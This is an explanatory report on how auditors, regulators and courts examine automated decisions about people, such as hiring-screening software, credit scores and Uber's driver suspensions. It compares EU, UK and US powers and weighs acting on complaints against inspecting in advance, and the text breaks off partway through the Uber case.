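# Third-party oversight of automated decisions: audits, regulators, and the choice between acting on complaints and inspecting in advance

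## Automated decisions about people, and who examines them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes alone or with little human involvement. Banks use such software to grant or refuse loans, insurers to set premiums, public agencies to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and employers to sort job applications. Third-party oversight means that someone who neither built nor uses the system examines it. The examiner may be a hired auditor, a judge, an academic, a reporter or a watchdog, which is a body (usually public) whose job is to examine others' decisions and which has some power to act on what it finds. People who agree that outsiders should examine these systems disagree about whether they should do so after somebody complains of harm or earlier.

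Hiring is a good place to start, because researchers have studied it closely and several governments already regulate it.

### From application to rejection

Pymetrics screens job applicants for employers using short online games that applicants play. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

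Before anyone applies, the employer picks at least 50 people who already do the job, and pymetrics trains a model to distinguish their gameplay from that of random people in its database. This selection is the employer's main influence on the model and the first point where bias can enter. If the firm has mostly hired one sort of person, the model may favor similar applicants.

The applicant then plays 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and appetite for risk. A game may measure a trait badly, or the trait may have little to do with the job. Pymetrics reuses the results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect a person's applications to several employers.

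Next, the model turns the results into a score between 0 and 1. The games do not ask about race, but the pattern of play can act as a proxy for it if racial groups tend to play differently. Finally, a cut-off converts the score into a recommendation. In the standard version, a score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend", though some employers prefer traffic-light colours or five tiers. Applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite recommendations despite being nearly identical by the model's measure. On average, 41.8% of applications fall below the cut-off. Employers receive about 2,400 applications per position and can't read them all, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

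Many other systems process résumés, often using parts from several vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a part that is harmless alone can cause harm when combined with others. Suppose the software that extracts data from a résumé leaves a blank wherever it finds a foreign qualification. The blank does no harm until another vendor's ranking model deducts points for it, and the applicant is rejected for scoring below the employer's cut-off.

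Language models that screen applications make errors of their own. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) tested cover letters that eleven models each wrote for the same 500 candidates. The screening models consistently preferred letters by certain models and were biased towards their own, so a candidate's choice of writing tool could affect the outcome regardless of merit. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could infer ethnic background from prose even when the résumé had no name or other identifying details. It found no effect on who was shortlisted, but its tests were too coarse to detect a small one.

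A pymetrics applicant sees the games and the employer's answer, but not the 50 employees, the weight of each trait, the score or the cut-off. With other systems, applicants may not even know that they were scored. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a guide from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, warns that a low score may mean rejection before a human recruiter can review the application. In January 2026 two American applicants sued Eightfold, a hiring platform that large employers use. They allege that it secretly gave applicants "likelihood of success" scores from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), and that it did not let them view or correct the information it held, according to Fortune (2026).

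Even an applicant who saw everything in their own file could not see a bias against a group, because that takes everyone's results. The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome. Dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Across all the pymetrics applications, the model recommended 58.3% of White applicants, the most selected group, and 52.5% of Black applicants:

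52.5% ÷ 58.3% = 0.90

A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, New York City's rules for hiring software require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median.

### The 2017 call for a watchdog

A right to an explanation would be one remedy for the applicant's ignorance. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data, to apply from 2018. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR would not give people this right, although researchers, officials and journalists widely said it would.

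Their argument rests on the difference between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached a particular decision. They looked for a right to the second kind in three places:

- Article 22 lets people ask for human intervention, give their view and contest certain automated decisions. It does not mention an explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted it in the binding text, and the negotiators left it out.
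- Articles 13 and 14 oblige a company to tell people about "the logic involved". But this duty applies around the time the company collects the data, before there is any decision to explain.
- Article 15 gives people access to the same information on request, at any time. This is the best candidate, and Wachter and colleagues concede that the wording alone can't rule it out. They rely on its forward-looking language ("envisaged consequences") and on how countries had applied a similar right under the EU's 1995 directive.

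On their reading, people were left with a "right to be informed" about the system in general. Article 22's protections covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might avoid them by having a person nominally approve the result.

In older cases, trade secrets further limited what people could learn about decisions made about them. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people could learn which data SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, used in their credit scores, but not the weights, the formula or the groups to which SCHUFA compared them. The court also held that SCHUFA had made no automated decision, since a human made the final one. Austria's Data Protection Commission was less consistent. It once accepted that the duty to explain could extend to the criteria and their weights, but said trade secrets might limit it case by case. In another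 case it found no individual automated decision, because the company had judged the person by a peer group's data.

Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed that a trusted third party examine automated systems in confidence, including the grounds for specific decisions. A company may have good reason to keep its formula from the public, and a lay person might not understand it, but neither problem would prevent a confidential expert audit. The EU could assign the audits to its existing data protection authorities or create a new regulator for them, and they could take place before a system went into use, after, or both. The Guardian reported the proposal within days in *AI watchdog needed to regulate automated decision-making, say experts* (2017). Wachter said the body should have "the power to scrutinise and audit algorithms", according to ITPro's *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination*.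 In the same article, Mittelstadt warned that accountability under the GDPR was "not at all guaranteed" and would depend on the courts.

The recommendation for such a body takes up one paragraph of the article and does not mention staff, money or technical skill. The next recommendation is for more research, because it was unclear how anyone could explain complex systems in practice.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in another SCHUFA case, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025, in an Austrian case, it held that people have a right to an explanation of how the system used their data. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The authority or court thus plays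 a small part of the trusted third party's role, but only when somebody asks.

According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, British law largely prohibited employers from making solely automated decisions until February 2026 and now allows them with safeguards. But the British regulator counts a decision as automated if the person who approves it can't genuinely influence the outcome.

### The examiners

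No single body does what the 2017 proposal described. Several kinds of outsider each do part of it, with very different legal powers.

Data protection authorities, such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforce the law on personal data in every sector. For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers who had volunteered, and found that many were likely making solely automated decisions and telling candidates too little. The ICO describes this work as "not an audit or investigation", and employers with something to hide had no reason to volunteer.

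A sector regulator covers one field or one kind of harm, and should know it better than a general regulator. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the federal law against job discrimination. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces a narrower law, Local Law 144. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a bias audit and notice to candidates.

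Ombudsmen investigate complaints from individuals, usually free of charge. Most handle complaints about public bodies, and some about banks or insurers. They typically recommend a remedy, though some can impose one.

A court acts when somebody sues, and it can force the other side to hand over documents. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants accuse a large maker of hiring software of discrimination. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that claims under California law could proceed. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. To belong to the group, they must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, which applicants can't see. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday now wants the judge to break up the group and says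 there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

A public audit office checks how a government spends money and runs its programmes, and reports to parliament. It generally chooses its own subjects, so it can examine a fraud-detection system that nobody has complained about. Private employers are mostly outside its remit.

New York City's rules, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces, bar people from auditing an employment decision tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The company under examination still usually hires and pays the auditor.

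Some researchers and journalists examine a company's automated decisions without its permission or any legal power over it. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), researchers acted as the employer, giving fourteen language models a job posting and a candidate profile and asking for a yes or no on a callback. They used 24,024 pairs of profiles to test for racial bias and 48,048 to test for gender bias. The method is cheap, but it tests a model under the researchers' own instructions, and an employer may use the same model with different instructions and a different cut-off.

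These examiners may see only a system's outputs, the whole model, or something in between. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that when several vendors supply the parts, nobody sees enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. Vendors don't know how their tools perform at each customer, and employers can't inspect the tools they bought. Their claim seems right for many systems but too strong as a general rule. The pymetrics records, for example, covered 156 employers, although they showed the software's recommendations and not who was finally hired.

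### Audits, assessments and a company's own tests

An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated criterion, ending in a reported finding. An impact assessment is closer to a forecast, in which the organisation that plans to use a system writes down whom the system might harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it. Outsiders may read the document later, but the organisation is assessing itself. Internal testing may use the same calculations as an audit, but the company chooses what to measure and whether to publish the results.

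Three groups of researchers have examined pymetrics. The company's own researchers compared selection rates across all applications together and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had built them to avoid such gaps during training. Bommasani and colleagues worked under an agreement that gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto their findings. They also found no such gap across all applications together, but then analyzed each position separately, as the US guidelines require. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the selection-rate ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

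The three may all have been correct, because they asked different questions. The company's question happened to have an answer that favored the company, and an outsider's main advantage here was being free to ask a different one.

### What starts an examination, and when it comes

Writers on oversight often contrast "reactive" with "proactive" examination. Reactive oversight starts when a complaint, lawsuit or incident points to harm, while proactive oversight sets standards or inspects without waiting for a complaint. This contrast can confuse what triggers an examination with whether it happens before or after the system has hurt anyone.

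| Examination | What triggers it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A person reports harm | Nearly always after |
| Random inspection | The examiner's own choice | Either, since the system is already in use |
| Yearly audit | The calendar | The first can come before; later ones follow a year of decisions |
| Licence | A company's request to sell or use a system | Before |

People merge the two scales because they often match, but they don't always. A union that hears of a planned screening tool can complain before the tool rejects any applicants. The ICO's review of recruitment was proactive because the regulator chose the subject itself, but the employers it spoke to were already using automation on real candidates. For anyone those systems had already wrongly turned down, the review came after the harm, as an investigation prompted by a complaint would have.

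## What regulators may demand, order and punish

The employers in the ICO's recruitment review took part voluntarily. When a company won't cooperate, a regulator needs legal powers to take four steps: obtain information, enter its premises and test the system, order the company to change or stop using the system, and fine it. European regulators have all four powers, at least in law. In the United States, the federal agency for job discrimination can demand evidence, but it needs a settlement or a court for nearly everything after that.

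| Legal system | Obtain information | Enter and test | Order a change or a stop | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Any information the authority needs | Audits, access to premises | Yes, including a ban on processing | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act | Documents and data sets; source code as a last resort | Inspections, product samples | Yes, including withdrawal from the market | Up to €15 million or 3%; €35 million or 7% for banned practices |
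| UK data protection law | Documents, interviews, commissioned reports | Audits, entry to premises | Yes | Up to £17.5 million or 4% |
| US federal job discrimination law | Evidence relevant to a charge | Visits within the same investigation | Only through a settlement or a court | None, though courts award back pay and damages |
| California privacy law | Subpoenas | Audits | Yes | Up to $7,988 per intentional violation |

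Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage, the maximum fine is whichever is higher, except that for smaller firms under the AI Act it is whichever is lower.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 58 of the GDPR lets every data protection authority audit a company, order it to provide information, and obtain access to its premises and all the personal data it holds. The authority does not have to wait for a complaint. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* lists the measures an authority can then take: warnings, reprimands, fines, orders to comply, and a ban on processing the data. A ban could do more harm than a fine to a lender that scores every applicant by software.

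Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. The higher one, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, applies to breaches of people's rights, including the rules on automated decisions, and to companies that ignore an authority's order. Most organisational failures, such as skipping a required impact assessment, fall under the lower ceiling, which is half as much. The Dutch authority has fined Uber under Article 83. Each country decides whether its authority may fine public bodies, so in some countries a benefits agency can receive an order but not a fine.

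These powers cover any use of personal data. Article 22 also restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

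The word "solely" is hard to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, as in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

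The German court that referred the case recognized that if only the lender decides, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because SCHUFA made no decision. The lender can't explain it either, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The Court of Justice avoided this result by treating the score itself as the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit, so the question was whether a score is a decision. The Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A score therefore counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

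The ruling lets regulators go to the company that has the formula, as well as the one that turned the applicant down. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* also points out that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An authority can therefore act against an unlawful system before any applicant objects. It is less certain that the ruling covers hiring software, since the Court was asked about credit agencies, but the reasoning seems to fit a vendor if employers nearly always follow its "do not recommend" results.

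The Court did not settle OQ's own case but sent it back to Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised this kind of scoring. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts that it did, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their production. OQ had complained to Hesse's data protection authority in October 2018. The authority took until June 2020 to reject her complaint, and the Court ruled more than five years after she made it.

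### The AI Act: powers now, duties later

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, treats software as a product. National "market surveillance authorities" enforce it. These are the same type of body that checks whether toys and machines are safe. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

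Under the current wording, which the European Commission's *Article 74* sets out, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the data sets it used for training, validation and testing. Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
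- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it could do with the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

Requiring other tests first protects trade secrets, but an authority without skilled staff may struggle to show that those tests fell short. Source code may also be the wrong thing to ask for, because a trained model's behaviour depends largely on its parameters, the numbers set during training on data. Article 74 does not mention parameters by name.

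General EU product law also allows the same authorities to acquire a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely. In principle, a regulator could sign up as an employer and submit invented candidates to a hiring tool.

#### The new central regulator

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It made the European Commission's AI Office the only enforcer for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include many of the systems that banks use, which stay with national financial supervisors.

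If an AI company builds a hiring assistant on its own language model, the AI Office supervises the company and a national authority supervises the employers who use the assistant. If a start-up builds the same assistant on a model licensed from someone else, the national authority supervises both the start-up and the employers.

The Office has powers at all four steps. It can ask for information by "simple request", which a company may decline, or require it by formal decision. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company obstructs them and a judge's permission where national law requires it. The Office can order the company to give access to a system, explain it and keep its data. It may also bring in independent experts and auditors. If it finds a breach, it can order the company to fix it, or accept the company's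 promises and make them binding.

In the meantime, the Office can compel compliance with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, could be charged up to €500,000 for each day it refuses an inspection.

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the Act's scale of fines. For most breaches, providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €600,000 for a small firm with a turnover of €20 million. Giving an authority false or incomplete information carries a smaller fine, of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A large company with something serious to hide might choose to risk the smaller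 fine, although an authority that discovered the truth could also fine it for the breach it had hidden.

#### What affected people and rights bodies can ask for

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be a victim, so a union or charity can complain. The authority must take the complaint "into account", which is a weak duty. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints only about systems the AI Office supervises and requires complainants to identify themselves. A rejected applicant would therefore need to know who built the underlying model to choose the right regulator.

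The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk AI system. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions that are not solely automated. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. But the AI Act's list of breaches that carry the 3% fine leaves out Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends largely on national law. The AI Office can impose fines for refusals, but it has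 no authority over most of the employers and lenders who owe explanations.

Under the original *Article 77*, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights could request the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since the amendment they must ask that authority, which gets the material from the company if necessary and passes it on "without undue delay", so they depend on how quickly it acts. The new text widens what they can ask for, from documentation to "any information or documentation", and leaves intact any power they have under other laws to approach a company directly. Before the amendment passed, Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) objected in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* that the changes were going ahead without an adequate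 impact assessment.

#### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties that matter most for automated decisions, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. For a hiring, credit or benefits system, *Article 113*, the Act's timetable, and the transitional rules now work like this:

- Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned certain practices outright, such as inferring workers' emotions for reasons other than medicine or safety.
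- Since 2 August 2026, the Act has applied in general, including Articles 74, 77, 85 and 86.
- From 2 December 2027, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties on those who make and use them, will apply.
- By 2 August 2030, older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply too.

Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the bans, the transparency rules and the duties on general-purpose models among the provisions regulators can enforce now, but not the high-risk rules.

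Authorities already have powers over high-risk systems, but the rules that define those systems and set their requirements take effect sixteen months later. Until then, the power to demand source code is nearly useless, because an authority may use it only to check compliance with those requirements. It is also unclear whether job applicants can enforce the right to an explanation yet. An applicant can cite an article already in force, but the employer can reply that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027.

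Many systems may remain exempt for longer. If a provider puts a private-sector hiring tool on the market before the December 2027 date, the high-risk rules will not cover it unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council specified that the provider can also keep selling new copies of the same type and model under this exemption. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Pymetrics trained a new model for every position, and it is unclear whether a new model inside an unchanged product would count as a significant change.

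### Britain: more freedom to automate, more power to investigate

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of its version with looser rules that took effect in February 2026. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

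The new rules move the checks on an automated decision from before it is made to afterwards. A British employer no longer has to find an exception before automating rejections, and rejected applicants get a right to object.

The same Act gave the ICO new powers and is turning it into the Information Commission. The regulator could already demand information, audit organisations and enter premises, if necessary with a warrant. It can now also compel people to attend an interview and answer questions, and order a company to commission a technical report on a subject it chooses. The company nominates the expert and pays for the report, but the regulator must approve the nomination.

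British financial regulators have long used similar reports. They suit a regulator that can't afford to employ a specialist in every kind of model, and the company does not choose the question, as it would in a voluntary audit. But the company proposes who answers it, so the report's independence depends heavily on how often the regulator rejects the company's choice.

### The United States: subpoenas, lawsuits and the federal retreat

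The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can demand evidence relevant to a "charge", its name for a formal complaint, and issue a subpoena if the employer refuses. A commissioner can also file a charge, so the agency does not depend entirely on victims coming forward. It cannot fine anyone, but it can sue a private employer if it has first tried and failed to settle.

Regulators can still obtain payments and restrictions through settlements. In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 after the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that its software automatically rejected female applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. Later that year the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The agency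 said the software had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. No American statute gives regulators a general power to shut down unfair decision systems, but a company may agree to stop using one to avoid a trial.

In private lawsuits in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other through a process called discovery, and a judge can enforce the demand. In July 2025, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* ordered Workday to identify employers that had enabled certain AI features, which no applicant could have found out alone. But discovery usually starts in earnest only after the case has survived the first attempts to dismiss it, so plaintiffs have to make a plausible accusation before they see the evidence.

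Many accusations that software discriminates rest on disparate impact, which means liability for unequal results without proof of intent. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into law in 1991. An employer can defend a practice that produces unequal results by showing that the job requires it.

The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its remaining charges based only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising the theory in its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal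 money. The housing department proposed a similar step in January 2026.

The retreat matters more for software than for human managers. A biased manager may leave an email or a remark that shows intent, but a model has no intent to find. Disparate-impact law exists for cases like the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found in some pymetrics positions. If federal agencies pursue only deliberate discrimination, they have little reason to look for such gaps.

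An executive order can't repeal a statute, so people can still sue. When the commission closes a charge, the worker gets a letter that permits a lawsuit, but loses an investigator with subpoena power and has to find a lawyer. States can also act. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, after alleging that its underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

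California has written the most extensive rules, which cover far more decisions than New York City's hiring law. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have stated that the state's discrimination law applies to automated hiring tools. Employers must keep the related data for four years, so investigators can examine it even when a complaint arrives late. By 1 January 2027, many businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must also comply with separate privacy regulations, which require them to tell people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result, and in some cases let people opt out. The state's privacy agency can audit businesses, order them to stop a violation, and fine them a few thousand dollars for each one. If it treated each of 10,000 applicants as a separate violation, the fines could total tens of millions of dollars.

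The federal government may try to undo some of this. In December 2025, another executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Where the powers stop

EU and British data protection law can apply to foreign companies, but officials can't easily visit them. The EU's AI Office, for example, can enter only premises in the EU. Foreign companies can also dispute whether the law applies to them. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both the fine and the order in October 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement and government agencies. Two years later a higher tribunal held that British law did apply, and sent the case back.

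**Systems that only advise a human.** The special rules on automated decisions mostly don't apply when a human exercises real judgment. The GDPR's rules cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing, Britain's cover decisions without meaningful human involvement, and California's privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for companies to escape the GDPR's rules by placing a nominal human at the end, but an authority still has to show that the human follows the score. The best evidence would be how often staff depart from it. If recruiters reject 99 of every 100 applicants whom the software marks down, the software is in effect deciding. This is difficult to prove if the company keeps no record of overrides, and none of these laws plainly requires such a record in every case. General data protection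 and discrimination law still covers purely advisory tools, but without the special right to a human review.

**Staff and money.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had a budget of $455 million in fiscal year 2024 and received 88,531 new charges, covering all kinds of job discrimination. The administration asked Congress for about $435 million for fiscal 2026. The ICO had roughly 1,000 staff in 2024–25 and received more than 40,000 data protection complaints, or about 40 per employee across the whole organisation. The AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025, before the Digital Omnibus gave it more systems to supervise. The amended Act requires the Office to have "adequate resources" but names no sum. The Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

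The deadline for countries to designate authorities under the Act was August 2025. In summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their official contact points, and three more countries were awaiting final approval at home. Several countries had yet to appoint authorities for some kinds of AI system. In those countries, the authority from which an equality body must request documents under the new Article 77 may not exist.

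**Appeals.** Companies can challenge regulators' decisions in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine that the AI Office imposes, but under the EU treaties a challenge does not by itself suspend the decision. In Britain, by contrast, the regulator can't collect a penalty until the appeals are over, so Clearview could leave its 2022 fine unpaid while the tribunals considered jurisdiction. Unless the regulator has declared the matter urgent, an appeal there normally also suspends an order to change or stop a system, so the company can keep using the system on new people until the appeal ends.

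## The case for acting on complaints

Regulators have wide powers but too few people to inspect every employer and lender that scores people by software, so someone has to choose the few systems that get a proper examination. The case for acting on complaints is that the people a system has hurt have some idea of where to look.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

The political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) made the case for acting on complaints in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. They argued that the US Congress preferred to supervise government agencies this way, whereas critics said it neglected its duty to supervise them because it launched few inquiries of its own. In this "fire alarm" oversight, legislators create procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking the law, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or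 Congress. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators themselves examine a sample of an agency's work to look for violations.

Part of their explanation is that alarms serve legislators' own interests. Legislators on patrol waste time on conduct that bothers none of their voters, and since they see only a small sample, they miss much of the conduct that does. Through alarms, they learn about the problems voters care about, and the people who complain do much of the work of finding them. But McCubbins and Schwartz also thought alarms served the law better. Statutes are often so vague that nobody can tell whether an agency has broken one until somebody complains, and the complaint is an occasion to settle what the statute means. The SCHUFA ruling came about this way, because one woman wanted to know how the company had scored her.

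Following up complaints can catch more offenders than random inspection, even when most complaints are mistaken. To illustrate roughly, suppose 1,000 employers use screening software, 20 of them unlawfully, and a regulator can investigate 50 a year. If it picks them at random, it will catch one offender a year on average. If it instead investigates 50 employers that have each drawn a complaint, and nine in ten of those complaints are mistaken, it will catch five. In this example, complaints do better than random inspection as long as more than 2% of them are correct. However, a regulator that chose its targets well would also do better than random inspection, and complaints lead only to harm that somebody has noticed.

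Oversight through complaints also requires a government to give people the means to complain, not just wait to hear from victims. McCubbins and Schwartz described a legislature that had given outsiders the means to examine and challenge decisions. For automated decisions, that means a right to obtain one's own data, a right for a union or charity to complain on behalf of a group, and an authority or court that has to respond.

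### When paying afterwards works

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares rules set in advance with liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it has done. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official has to work out which precautions those are. Shavell was writing about lawsuits for damages, but much of the reasoning also applies to fines that follow a complaint. He identified four conditions that favour liability over regulation.

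First, the company must know more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it. This is usually true of automated decisions. Uber could count how often its fraud software wrongly accused a driver, while a regulator would have to ask. This is less true when a vendor knows the model and an employer knows the job, since neither may know the whole risk. A company may also have the data but never run the right comparison, although the prospect of paying gives it a reason to.

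Second, the company must be able to pay. If it would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, it has little reason to worry about harm beyond what it can pay for. Most large platforms and banks can pay. A start-up whose software screens applicants for a hundred employers may not be able to, because it can do a lot of damage while having few assets.

Third, the company must expect to face a claim. Suppose that having a person check each decision costs €1 million a year and prevents €3 million of wrongful losses. A company that must pay for every loss will hire the checkers. If victims claim for only a quarter of their losses, the checks save the company only €750,000, which is less than they cost. This condition is the least likely to hold for automated decisions, because each loss may be small, the victim may not know that software was involved, and tracing the loss to a fault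 in the software is hard. Claims Journal reports that there has been little litigation over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use it. Larger penalties can make up for missing claims. In the example, charging four times the proven loss would restore the company's reason to check. European data protection fines can work like this, because the ceiling depends on the company's turnover, not on the complainants' losses.

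Fourth, handling claims must cost less than enforcing rules in advance. Liability costs money only when somebody brings a claim, whereas inspections and paperwork also burden companies whose systems harm nobody. The difference could be large in hiring, where surveys find that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools. Pymetrics alone trained separate models for more than 1,700 positions, and a rule requiring advance approval of each model would have meant more than 1,700 reviews. But a single lawsuit about software can take years and require expert witnesses, so the saving depends on lawsuits being rare.

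Shavell thought that liability was generally better on two counts, because companies know more than regulators about the risks they create and because liability costs less to administer. He thought regulation was better where companies might go bankrupt or victims might not sue, and concluded that societies should often use both. For automated decisions made by large companies, the case for relying on complaints depends mainly on whether enough victims come forward.

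### Fairness and restraint

There are also moral reasons to start with a complaint. A complaint concerns a real person who says they lost something, such as a job or a loan. The company can answer it with evidence, for example by showing that a driver did take a detour or that an employee reviewed the file. An official who inspects a system before anyone has used it has to rely on a forecast of whom it might hurt, which the company can't easily disprove.

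Acting on complaints also leaves companies free to start using lawful software without asking permission. When a regulator has to approve tools in advance, its wrongful refusals are harder to notice than its wrongful approvals. People harmed by an approved tool can complain, but if the regulator blocks a tool that would have treated applicants better than tired recruiters do, the applicants who would have got the job never find out. A regulator who hears only about wrongful approvals will tend to become too strict.

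The weakness of this argument is that the first victims suffer for the sake of everyone else's freedom. That seems tolerable when the loss is small and the company can put it right, as with a wrongly declined credit card. It is harder to accept when people lose their income and can't wait for an investigation, as happened with Uber's drivers.

### The Uber case

Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and their passenger ratings. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it suspended some drivers it had flagged for taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, to permanent removal. Drivers who lost access could no longer earn money through Uber.

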